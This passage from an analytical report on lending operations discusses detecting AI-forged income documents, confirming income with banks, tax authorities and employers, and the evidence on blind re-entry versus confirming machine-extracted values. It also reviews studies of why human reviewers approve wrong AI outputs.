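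A *cryptographic signature* gives much stronger evidence. The issuer uses a secret key to calculate the signature from the file's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing a single digit in the signed data makes the check fail. The software must also confirm that the key belongs to the issuer, since a forger can sign a file with his own key. Signed PDFs have also had weaknesses, including attacks that hide content in a file before it is signed and reveal it afterwards. The main obstacle for a lender is that many payslips are unsigned, and a printed or photographed copy of a signed one no longer carries the signature. Passport chips carry signed data, but a scan of the photo page does not capture that data.

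Issuers could also add an invisible watermark to each page. *VeriOrigin* (2026) tested this on 100 documents, and software used the watermark to locate altered fields with an F1 score of 0.955, where 1 means finding every altered area with no false alarms. This works only if the employer or bank marks the page before releasing it, and damage to the image can make alterations harder to locate.

Some AI companies mark the images their models produce. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier*, OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata to images from GPT-4o, but people need a special tool to read it and can remove it. Finding such a mark is good evidence that AI made the image, but a missing mark is very weak evidence that it did not.

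### How well people and software spot forgeries

The study closest to a lender's work is *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026). AI coding agents replaced the holder's name, address and identifiers in 47 genuine financial PDFs with those of three invented applicants, which produced 134 forged files. The agents left amounts, dates and balances unchanged. Three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing each reviewed one applicant's package. They knew the work was for research, but nobody told them that the files were altered.

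The reviewers returned 132 judgements and marked 115 files as clear. Only 14 judgements (10.6%) gave a reason based on an actual edit. All 14 concerned identifiers that did not match, such as two versions of an account number. No reviewer found an edit by its appearance. Some thought transactions looked cropped or backgrounds looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements also looked that way.

| Mismatched identifiers in the file | Judgements | Judgements that cited an edit |
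|---|---|---|
| Within the document | 23 | 9 |
| Only between documents | 78 | 5 |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

The mismatched identifiers in 101 of the 132 cases are some of the best evidence for automated screening, because software can compare identifiers easily. Software might find fewer than 101, since Ren and colleagues had the originals to help them. It would also raise false alarms, because honest applicants may have several accounts. The comparison would miss a forger who used the same false number throughout.

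The 10.6% figure comes from only three reviewers, each paid $25 or $30, and no package contained unaltered documents, so it is not a detection rate for underwriters in general. Changing an amount, as in the payslip example, may also leave different clues from changing a name. Ren and colleagues work for a company that sells forgery detection.

Members of the same group found a stronger result for software on receipts in *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026). They collected 935 AI-generated receipts and 300 genuine ones, and instructed five models to check each receipt's appearance, arithmetic and facts, then judge whether it was AI-generated. Thirty people rated only how realistic each receipt looked, typically in 14 seconds. The researchers counted a score of 3 or less out of 5 as judging the receipt fake.

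The next table applies the measured rates to the invented lender, which has 50 forged payslips among 5,000. The rates for payslips would differ, but the example shows how much false alarms matter when forgeries are rare.

| Detector | Forgeries flagged, of 50 | Genuine payslips flagged, of 4,950 | Share of flags that are forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 347 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | 114 | 26% |
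| People rating appearance | 39 | 594 | 6% |
| Grok 4 | 50 | 4,470 | 1% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 6 | 84 | 6% |

Even with the best detectors, most flagged applications would come from honest applicants. A lender should therefore seek confirmation before rejecting a flagged application.

The people in this study were at a disadvantage because nobody asked them to check the sums. Claude Sonnet 4 reported a wrong sum on 97% of the fake receipts. The image generator had drawn the numbers without calculating them, a flaw that Zhang and colleagues expect to fade as generators improve. They estimate that the model's F1 score would fall only from 0.975 to 0.918 without the arithmetic clues, since it also flagged odd addresses and unlikely items. A person editing a payslip can use a calculator to make the totals add up.

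Results with stronger image generators are less encouraging. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 members of the public real and generated photographs of the kind people submit in consumer disputes. On receipts and similar papers, participants wrongly rejected 51% of the real images and missed 29% of the fakes. The four AI models in the study never rejected a real image of any kind, but on average they detected only 6% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, one of the best generators.

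The four models in that study tended to make the same mistakes as each other, while people made largely different ones. Adding a person may therefore help more than adding a second model. That person would need a different task from the usual extraction review, with time to examine the whole file and instructions to look for contradictions.

### Confirming the facts at the source

A lender can avoid much of the problem by getting the information from somebody other than the applicant, because false figures won't match it even if the forgery is perfect. In the worked example, data sent directly by the bank would show monthly deposits of $2,100 instead of the forged $3,150, and a record from the tax authority would show about $32,000 for last year instead of the forged $48,000.

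With a *bank data connection*, the applicant gives permission and the bank sends the transactions to the lender electronically. The applicant has no chance to edit a statement, and no model has to read the data because it is already structured. The connection doesn't show why a payment arrived, so a friend could send $3,150 a month with "salary" in the description. It also omits any debts at a bank that the applicant hasn't connected.

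A *tax transcript* is a tax authority's summary of a tax return. In the United States, a lender can request one from the Internal Revenue Service with the applicant's permission. Comparing the transcript with the applicant's tax form exposes changes to the form, but the transcript covers a past year, so it won't show that the applicant lost his job last month. It also includes any false income that the applicant reported to the tax authority.

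*Payroll providers*, the companies that calculate wages for employers, can confirm current pay and employment. Checking a payslip against their records exposes edits, but the records don't cover every employer. They also contain whatever the employer entered, and a dishonest employer can put a friend on the payroll for a few months.

A lender can also telephone the employer. This works for firms outside the payroll databases and can establish whether the applicant still works there. The lender must find the number independently, because the number on a forged payslip may lead to an accomplice even if the software extracted it correctly.

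Source checks are very good at exposing altered documents, but they only partly establish whether the statement is true. Combining independent sources helps. For example, staged salary payments may pass a check made through a bank connection, but they won't create a matching tax record for the previous year.

Australian mortgage brokers, who arrange 81.6% of the country's new home loans, are getting similar advice. Executives at two broker groups warned members not to rely on client-supplied documents or lenders' technology (Martin, 2026, *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny*). Industry bodies have since backed verification with the customer's consent (Martin, 2026, *Broker bodies spell out what to do when loan documents look altered*). *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends matching the strength of the check to the decision that depends on the document.

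The cost rule used for thresholds can help with that choice. Suppose a source check costs $10, 1% of files contain a forged income figure and the check exposes 90% of the forgeries. Checking every file is worthwhile if a missed forgery costs the lender more than about $1,100 on average, which seems likely for a mortgage. The calculation leaves out the extraction score because a clearly printed income figure may need confirmation as much as a blurred one.

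## Confirming a filled-in value versus entering it again blind

Many values in a loan file can't be confirmed by an outside source, and even a source check starts from a name or account number that a model read from a page. A reviewer therefore still has to check the model's reading, either by prefill verification or by blind re-entry. The invented lender uses prefill verification, and its 70% catch rate leaves 960 errors a month in the reviewed values. If a different method raised the catch rate to 95%, 160 would remain, and the residual error rate across all values would fall from 0.88% to 0.48%.

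### How each protocol works

In prefill verification, the reviewer sees a value already in the field, such as $4,700 for gross pay, and accepts or corrects it. The software then stores the result as final. A reviewer who accepts the value without looking at the page leaves the same record as one who checked it first.

In blind re-entry, the gross pay field is empty, and the reviewer types $4,200 from the payslip. Software puts the typed and machine-extracted values into the same format and accepts the value if they match. Otherwise, somebody goes back to the page and decides. *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil* describes this arrangement for paper questionnaires. Health professionals typed the answers, while technical staff scanned the forms and had software read the marks. When staff first compared the two versions, 2.67% of answers differed, and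 staff settled each difference by checking the paper form.

In clinical research, two people often enter the same form without seeing each other's work, and a third, the *adjudicator*, settles any differences. A bank could do the same and compare the result with the machine's value, but it would pay for two readings of everything. This method seems best for small jobs that need very reliable answers, such as labelling the sample used to set a threshold. Stanford researchers used a similar method to build their answer key for 200 court cases. Three law students read each case separately, and the majority decided the answer.

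Mixed designs hide the machine's value only some of the time. A lender could leave the income and account number fields empty but fill in the employer's address. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* describes a vaccine trial in the Philippines that limited repeat entry in a similar way. Two officers independently entered every form for children in the main trial, while forms for other participants were entered once.

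Another mixed design hides the machine's value until the reviewer commits to an answer. The reviewer types $4,200, and the software locks that entry, then shows that the machine read $4,700. The same reviewer looks at the page again and chooses between the two values. This avoids paying a second person, but the reviewer makes the final choice knowing what the machine read, so the software should keep the locked entry for later quality assurance.

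### Why independence matters

Suppose the model has misread gross pay as $4,700. Under blind re-entry, the comparison misses the error only if the reviewer also types $4,700. If reviewers get 1% of values wrong, and one in ten of those mistakes matches the model's wrong value, the probability of a miss is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. About three of the 3,200 errors in the invented lender's queue would go undetected.

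With a filled-in field, the error passes whenever the reviewer accepts the displayed value, which happens 30% of the time at the invented lender. Showing the value therefore makes the reviewer 300 times as likely to repeat the machine's mistake as entering it blind would. The reviewer may be just as careful in both cases, but seeing the machine's value makes their reading depend on it.

The readings are never fully independent, because the model and the person look at the same page. A crease can make a 2 look like a 7 to both. If the model copies the year-to-date total, a reviewer whose screen says only "gross pay" may copy it too, so the label should say "gross pay for this month". People can also choose the wrong value when the two readings differ. A catch rate of 95% allows for about 157 missed errors a month from these causes, plus the three missed because the readings match by chance.

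Blind re-entry also protects values that the machine read correctly. If reviewers mistype 1% of the 36,800 correct values in the queue, comparing their entries with the machine's flags all 368 mistakes. With a filled-in field, a reviewer who wrongly changes a correct value puts an error into the file without that check.

Matching entries can still be wrong. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry*, compared machine reading of patient questionnaires with single and double typing. They treated a value as correct when all three versions agreed and consulted the paper only when they differed, so they could not find an error that all three shared. In about 21,600 tick-box fields, machine reading and double typing each made one detectable error, and single typing made eight. Handwritten numbers were much harder, and a person had to interpret about 20% of them during scanning.

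### Experiments on typed data

Most experiments on these methods tested how well people check data that other people typed. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) gave 195 undergraduates 30 data sheets each and randomly assigned them to type the data once, type it once and check it by eye, or enter it twice. Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as double entry, and was not significantly better than typing once with no check. Because of the remaining errors, two-thirds of the students who checked by eye got the wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common measure of a questionnaire's reliability.

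Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, came closer to a bank's situation by planting errors in a spreadsheet before the students arrived. Each of 38 students checked 680 entries. Those who compared the screen with the paper left an average of 12.4 errors, while those who typed everything again left 0.5. The seven who checked the screen while somebody read the paper aloud left 1.1.

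The advantage of double entry was smaller in some later work. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), a poster from the same university, reports that checking by eye left at least twice as many errors as double entry. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), Barchard, Freeman and colleagues gave 412 students 20 data sheets with planted errors and again found double entry clearly the most accurate. Whenever students in the double-entry group left an error, they had made the two entries match each other instead of the paper, sometimes introducing a new error in the process.

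That finding applies directly to banks, where a reviewer who sees "your entry: $4,200; system: $4,700" can clear the alert by typing $4,700. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving mismatches to a new person. A bank could also show that person the two values in random order, without revealing which came from the machine, and require them to read the page again.

Professional operators did better than chance but worse than the students' best results. In *A comparison of error detection rates* (2003), Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues used 560 forms from a Japanese kidney transplant registry. Two operators typed the forms once and made errors in 358 of 104,720 fields. The team then compared retyping with having one operator read the typed data aloud while another checked it against the form. The last column applies each catch rate to the 3,200 errors in the invented lender's queue.

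| Method | Operator | Catch rate | Errors left at the invented lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retyping | Different from the first | 88.3% | 374 |
| Retyping | Same as the first | 69.0% | 992 |
| Reading aloud | Different from the first | 59.5% | 1,296 |
| Reading aloud | Same as the first | 39.9% | 1,923 |

Retyping caught about 29 percentage points more errors than reading aloud, whoever did the work. A different operator caught about 19 points more than the original one, whichever method they used. Similarly, Snap Surveys' software help page *Verifying data entry* advises people not to verify their own input because they often repeat their mistakes. In a bank the model makes the first entry, so the reviewer is always a different "operator". The relevant figures are therefore 59.5% for reading aloud and 88.3% for retyping. Even 88.3% is below the 95% in the lender example.

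A broader review, *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023), found a smaller difference. It pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The pooled error rates were 0.29% for single entry and 0.14% for double entry. Most of the papers had no comparison group, and teams that used double entry may have differed in other ways, so the review can't show how many errors double entry would remove from the same data. It also cites error rates of 16% to 30% for human inspection in other fields, so a 70% catch rate for checking by eye seems plausible.

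However, Mauri, Karampoiki and colleagues (2008), in *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, cite a clinical trial in which double entry did not significantly reduce errors. Their own study tested hidden audits and corrections, not double entry, and found no improvement in one data manager's accuracy over time. The data manager made more mistakes near the end of a long form than near the beginning. A reviewer who has to type all 40 fields of a mortgage file may have the same problem, which is a reason to put income and account numbers first.

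The results of the typing experiments apply only partly to machine-read values. A reviewer who compares a screen with a page does much the same work whether a clerk or a model filled the screen. But the operators in the Japanese study made about one error in 300 fields, while one value in twelve is wrong in the invented lender's queue. Reviewers may look harder when errors are common. Models also make different mistakes from typists, who hit wrong keys. A model may copy a real figure from the wrong column, and a reviewer checking by eye will find that figure on the page and may accept it. Blind re-entry should catch such errors relatively well, because a person starting from an empty field has no particular reason to choose the same wrong column.

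### A vendor's test with machine values

Hyperscience, a company that sells document software, tested filled-in values because its customers kept asking for them. Its designers gave data keyers 100 fields containing the machine's best guess, 50 of them wrong, and 100 empty fields. The keyers took the same time on both sets but made 9% more errors on the filled-in one. They were especially likely to miss small differences, such as a "1" in place of an "l", and made twice as many errors when checking long fields such as addresses.

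The company does not give the number of keyers, the type of document or the error counts, so chance could explain a 9% difference. The timing is also hard to apply elsewhere because half of the filled-in values were wrong and keyers had to retype them, which removed most of the potential time savings. In a queue where 92% of values are right, confirming would probably be faster than typing.

The comparison may also understate the accuracy of blind re-entry. Hyperscience counted the errors people made in empty fields, apparently without checking their entries against the machine's values, which would have flagged many of those errors. The company also points out that if it retrains its model on reviewed values, an error that a keyer accepts in a filled-in field becomes a training example and makes the same mistake more likely in future.

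### Where working from a model's answer helps

Several trials have found that people work faster, and often more accurately, when they start from a model's extraction. In each trial, the people working without the model had to search through long documents.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods within six systematic reviews, which collect results from published medical studies. The assisted method had a person check values that a version of Claude had extracted, while the human-only method had people do all the work. Across 9,341 items from 63 studies, the assisted method was 91.0% accurate and the human-only method 89.0%. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. The assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the team found it hard to track time consistently.

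The gain was much larger for hospital records. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, had three doctors and a medical student each extract data on 20 patients, ten by hand and ten by correcting a model's output. The median patient file had 279 notes. With the model's output and links to the supporting text, the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6, and accuracy rose from 68% to 89%. Only four people took part, and a single clinician produced the answer key.

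The time saved depended on the field. Finding the date of diagnosis took a median of 1.08 minutes by hand and 0.22 with the model. For smoking history and type of bowel disease, which are easier to find, the time did not differ significantly and accuracy was similar.

*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a Stanford study in which 66 law students reviewed debt-collection cases where the creditor had asked for judgment without a trial. The files averaged 55 pages. One group saw a model's recommendation on each legal requirement, with quotations from the file, and the other saw only the file. The assisted students were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. Accuracy improved most on the last payment date and the balance owed, which both required searching several pages.

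Accuracy combines catching real defects with leaving correct items alone, and a lender needs to separate the two. The counts below come from the published rates for the five requirements with more than one defect.

| Requirement | Accuracy, unaided | Accuracy, assisted | Real defects | Found unaided | Found assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 78% | 88% | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 91% | 24 | 18 | 16 |
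| Request matches complaint | 90% | 90% | 19 | 11 | 18 |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 87% | 92% | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The whole increase in defects found came from one requirement, comparing the request with the complaint. On the other four requirements, unaided students found 69 of 85 defects and assisted students found 68. Assisted students were more accurate on these four because they rejected fewer valid cases. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model's recommendation can improve accuracy and save time without helping reviewers find more defects.

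These three trials are good evidence for using a model. They don't show that a reviewer should see its answer before reading the page, because each compares a person who sees the answer with a person who has no model. Blind re-entry compares the model's reading with one the person makes without seeing it. As a rough guide to how often the two might differ, Gartlehner and colleagues found that their two methods disagreed on 22.8% of items. The methods' error rates add up to only 20%, so both answers must have been acceptable in some of those disagreements. Automatic comparison works much better for amounts and dates than for descriptions that people can word in several ways.

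In pooled clinical data, Garza and colleagues also found more errors when staff had to search for values. The error rate was 6.57% when staff collected values from medical records, more than 20 times the rate for typing from a structured form. A payslip is closer to the structured form because it is usually one page with printed labels. Finding every loan repayment in three months of bank statements, or an owner's share in a 200-page company file, is closer to collecting values from a medical record. If blind reviewers got 6.57% of correct values wrong, the invented lender would have about 2,400 false mismatches to settle each month, compared with about 110 at the typing rate.

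Assisted review is particularly weak at catching values the model missed. In the study of hospital records, these omissions were invisible to the reviewer. Missed items were also the most common error in both methods that Gartlehner and colleagues studied. A filled-in screen should therefore list every expected field, including the empty ones, and prompt the reviewer to search the document before confirming that a value is absent.

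### What the screen shows beside the value

Lenders that keep filled-in values can choose what evidence to show with them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, had 162 members of the public judge answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a model's explanation of the answer. The two right-hand columns of the table are calculated from the team's reported average accuracy and acceptance rates.

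| Evidence shown | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 84% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 41% | 98% |

The explanation was the fastest to read, but it cut the catch rate almost in half. This drop was not apparent from overall accuracy, which differed by only five points between the groups, a difference that was not significant. The result is partly due to the experiment's design, since the prompt told the model to justify each answer even when it was wrong. The participants were also not professional reviewers. Still, a lender has little reason to show a model's argument for a value next to it when it could show the relevant part of the page.

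This suggests a design in which the software highlights the line on the payslip where it found gross pay, but leaves the field empty for the reviewer to type what is there. The reviewer doesn't have to search, and a misread digit will still produce a mismatch. However, if the highlight surrounds only the year-to-date total, the reviewer may type $37,800 and repeat the software's error. Highlighting the whole row, with its column headings in view, would reduce that risk. None of the trials described here tested this design.

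### Time and cost

The evidence on speed is mixed. In the Japanese study, retyping took 74.8 hours, 29% longer than the 57.9 hours for reading aloud. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* also found double entry the slowest method. It cites the same result from Barchard and Pace and from Barchard and Verenikina (2013), but also cites another study that found double entry the fastest. A short number probably takes about as long to type as to confirm, but a long address takes much longer to type.

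The cost rule used for thresholds also shows whether the extra time is worthwhile. If e is the share of wrong values in the queue, Δk is the increase in the catch rate and L is again the loss from an error, blind re-entry is worth using when

extra cost per value < e × Δk × L.

If the invented lender's $0.20 review took 29% longer, it would cost about $0.06 more per value. About 9% of values would then produce a mismatch, through either a machine error or a reviewer's typing mistake. If each mismatch takes a minute to settle, that adds almost $0.04 per value. The total extra cost is just under $0.10 per value, or about $3,800 a month for the whole queue.

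If e is 8% and blind re-entry raises the catch rate from 70% to 95%, that expense is justified for any field where an error costs more than about $5. It is clearly justified for gross income, at $50 an error, and for the account number, at $500. It roughly breaks even for the employer's postcode and is a waste of money for the fax number. If blind re-entry raised the catch rate by only five points, the break-even loss would be about $24, so re-entering income would still save money, but much less.

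The vaccine trial in the Philippines shows why a lender shouldn't decide too early whether double entry is worthwhile. Its managers reviewed double entry after 12 months because the errors seemed very minor. They found that error rates had taken six to seven months to settle and varied considerably between types of form, and they kept double entry. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that double entry reduced errors in four drug trials but had little effect on the main results. That finding is less relevant to a lender, which needs each applicant's income to be right.

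None of these studies compared blind re-entry with prefill verification on bank documents. Hyperscience's test is the closest in method, but the company doesn't identify the documents it used. A lender could run the comparison itself at fairly low cost. To distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 88%, it would need about 80 wrong values for each method, which means reviewing 1,000 values if 8% of the queue is wrong. At 30 to 40 seconds per value, this would take a reviewer one or two days per method. Two people and an adjudicator would first have to establish the right answers, and each reviewer should use both methods on different files, so that a difference between reviewers isn't mistaken for a difference between methods. The sample would have to be larger if many of the errors came from the same payslip design.

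## Why reviewers approve wrong values

The invented lender's reviewers have the payslip in front of them and still approve 30% of the errors in their queue. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry that staff grow complacent and miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. Inattention is only one cause of these wrong approvals, and a remedy for one cause may not help with another.

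### Failing to look, and looking but agreeing

Suppose the model returns $4,700 for gross pay and the payslip shows $4,200. A reviewer who compares the two carefully will almost certainly notice, so an approval usually means that the reviewer glanced at the page or didn't look at all. If the model instead returns the year-to-date total of $37,800, the reviewer may look at the page, find that figure and approve it. Making reviewers look at the page would prevent the first mistake but not the second.

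Eye tracking can separate these failures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 32 students search screens of 24 letter-like shapes for a T or an O. Each target appeared on about one screen in ten. In the ordinary version of the task, the students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at 17.8% of all targets, and looked directly at another 14% without recognising them. A reviewer with a highlighted payslip has less searching to do, but both failures were common even with very simple shapes.

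### Saving effort

Checking a value takes time and concentration, while accepting it takes one click. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, describes the resulting incentive in a simple model. A correct decision is worth 1 to the person who makes it. Careful checking costs that person C and always gives the right answer, so it is worth 1 − C. Accepting the machine's answer is worth p, the probability that the machine is right. The person therefore checks only when

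1 − p > C.

If C is 0.05 and 92% of extracted values are right, as in the invented lender's queue, the reviewer checks them and corrects every error. If better extraction raises that share to 97%, the reviewer stops checking and 3% of values stay wrong, so more errors remain than before. Real reviewers miss some errors even when they try, but they have the same incentive to stop checking as extraction improves.

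The reviewer's decision to check a value follows the same form as the lender's cost rule for reviews, but the stakes differ. A missed income error costs the lender $50 and usually costs the reviewer nothing. Skipping the check can therefore make sense for the reviewer even when it is clearly bad for the lender.

### Anchoring and trust

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who has just read $4,700 on the screen may read a smudged 2 on the payslip as a 7. Reviewers also look less carefully after several hundred correct values, because they reasonably expect the next one to be correct.

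*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale while seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
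|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from trust and how much from anchoring. Distrust does not seem to be enough protection, though. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

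*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024) gives clearer evidence about trust. Participants searched images for target letters while a simulated model drew boxes around letters it identified as targets. As the model became more accurate, participants did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter, because they had stopped checking what was inside it. When the model was poor, participants who realised this searched more thoroughly and found more of the targets it had missed.

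Radiologists have to interpret a mammogram, but a reviewer can usually read the correct gross pay on the payslip. Reviewers will therefore probably reject wrong values more often than the radiologists did, at least in fields they can check by simple comparison.

### An experiment with extracted values

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025; final version 2026 in the *Harvard Data Science Review*) tested a task much closer to a lender's review screen. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted for a given year and category of emissions. Participants marked each value correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the values themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes language models had made in earlier work.

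They varied three conditions at random:

- The first three values were either all correct or all wrong.
- Participants who rejected a value either had to type the right one or did not.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The results include only the last seven tables, four of which contained wrong values. The payslip examples in the table below are invented.

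| Error | Similar error on a payslip | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | $4,700 instead of $4,200 | 82% |
| Real figure from the wrong cell | Year-to-date total instead of the month's pay | About 77% |
| Figure that breaks a definition | One-off bonus counted as regular pay | 31% |

Anybody who compares the digits carefully can spot a wrong one, so the 18% of digit errors that participants missed probably reflect poor checking or none. Most of the additional misses on definitions probably came from people who found the number and agreed with it. The definitions were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, so a lender can't assume that printing its definition of income beside the field will be enough. Participants spent about the same time on wrong values as on right ones (54 seconds against 55), so a lender that looked only for unusually quick approvals would have found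 few of these misses.

People also rejected correct values because they misunderstood a definition. Judging one correct figure required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

Participants who had to type a correction rejected fewer values. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, so accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with typing and 66% without, a difference that disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. For the invented lender, a catch rate one percentage point lower would leave 32 more errors a month, while changing one percentage point fewer of the 36,800 correct values would prevent 368 wrong changes. A typing requirement could therefore help a lender whose reviewers change too many correct values, but it would help little if they already change only one in 200.

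Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag wrong values and another correct them, so that flagging an error creates no extra work for the person who finds it.

Neither the bonus nor the early errors had a clear effect. Participants may already have been trying hard, or may have thought they had little chance of reaching the top 10%. Three correct values are also a weak test of trust, since a bank reviewer may see hundreds a day.

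Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct values but were still more accurate overall. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so another trait might explain the difference. A lender would do better to measure how many errors its reviewers catch than to select them by their attitudes to AI.

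The experiment has no group that read the tables without seeing a value, so it doesn't show how many errors the displayed values caused. The participants were not bank staff, and each catch rate comes from only one or two tables. More than half of the scored values were wrong, compared with 8% in the invented lender's queue. People who keep finding errors probably look harder, so even the 82% may be higher than a bank should expect.

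### Recruiters with better and worse tools

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 professional recruiters, who each decided whether the candidates in 44 job applications were good enough at mathematics for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had no AI tool, and the others had one of three tools whose accuracy they knew. The times and accuracy figures below are the averages for recruiters without a tool plus his estimated effects.

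| Tool's accuracy | Time per application | Recruiters followed the tool | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20.2 seconds | | 72.3% |
| 75% | 30.2 seconds | 53% | 75.4% |
| 85% | 18.8 seconds | 74% | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 18.8 seconds | 85% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% tool took about 60% longer than those with the 85% tool. The evidence is thin for Dell'Acqua's conclusion that a worse tool can produce better decisions. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The recruiters with the worse tool did better only on a finer measure that included how confident they were, and that result was borderline.

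Collins (2024) makes the stronger objection in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better tool would have been right more often if they had accepted everything it suggested. The tool was right 85% of the time by itself, but the recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. He also notes that the groups read different descriptions of their tools, such as "very well" instead of "well", so the wording may have affected them as much as the accuracy. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes the same pattern in research on automated diagnosis, where people rely more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but still less than its reliability warrants.

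The experiment is no reason for a lender to choose a worse model. If a worse model doubled the number of errors in the invented lender's queue, reviewers would have to catch 85% of them instead of 70% to leave the same 960 errors. The finding about time is more useful because it suggests that reviewers will spend less effort on each value as extraction improves. Reviewers have an advantage over the recruiters, who had to infer mathematical ability from a CV, because the correct value is usually on the page.

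### Rare errors and fading attention

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Becker and colleagues cite studies that found it among radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards. People may stop searching sooner or need stronger evidence to decide that something is a target.

A confidence threshold makes errors more common among the values reviewers see. If the invented lender's staff reviewed every value, 2% would be wrong. In the queue, 8% are wrong, so a reviewer who takes 30 seconds per value sees an error about every six minutes. Routing may therefore improve attention as well as save work. But errors are still rare at 8%, since these experiments typically use a rate of 10% to produce the effect.

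An auditor who later checks the auto-approved tier has a harder task, because only 0.5% of those values are wrong. At the same speed, the auditor would meet one error every 100 minutes on average. A sample of 4,000 values would contain about 20 errors. If the auditor caught half of them, the lender would estimate an error rate of 0.25% and might wrongly conclude that it could approve more values automatically.

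These experiments used cluttered screens of shapes, and nobody knows how large the effect is when a reviewer compares single values with a payslip. The effect may be larger when a reviewer has to search a long bank statement for loan repayments that the model missed.

Attention can also fade with time, regardless of the error rate. The experiment with extracted values lasted about ten minutes and the one with recruiters about an hour, so they provide little evidence about this. The recruiters spent less time on each application in the second half, but their accuracy hardly changed. A reviewer near the end of a working day may do worse.

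### Changing the screen and the task

Many systems show the reviewer a confidence score. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways. Showing how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when it was wrong but confident, while stating its overall accuracy did not. A lender could, for example, show reviewers that auditors had found gross pay wrong on 9 of the last 50 payslips with the same layout. These figures should come from careful re-reading, not from reviewers' own corrections.

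A high confidence score could mislead reviewers when a value is in the queue because it failed a rule. If the screen shows 0.998 beside a gross pay figure that doesn't match the other amounts, the reviewer may trust the score and dismiss the alert. It seems better to hide the score in such cases and show which rule failed.

A link to the relevant passage makes it easier to look at the page. In the Australian study of science articles, people caught somewhat more errors when they saw only the relevant paragraphs. But a model draws the highlight, which marks a passage as a box would, and people stop examining what is inside such boxes as the model becomes more accurate.

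Another common proposal is to ask for the person's judgement before showing the machine's answer. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the system had become worse, and 37.5% did so when asked.

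Physicians who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer did no better. In the final stage, they were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few participants, the gap may be chance, and over a third of them were still in training. The result is still a warning for lenders whose reviewers type a value, see the machine's version and then choose between the two. In full blind re-entry, a separate adjudicator makes that choice instead.

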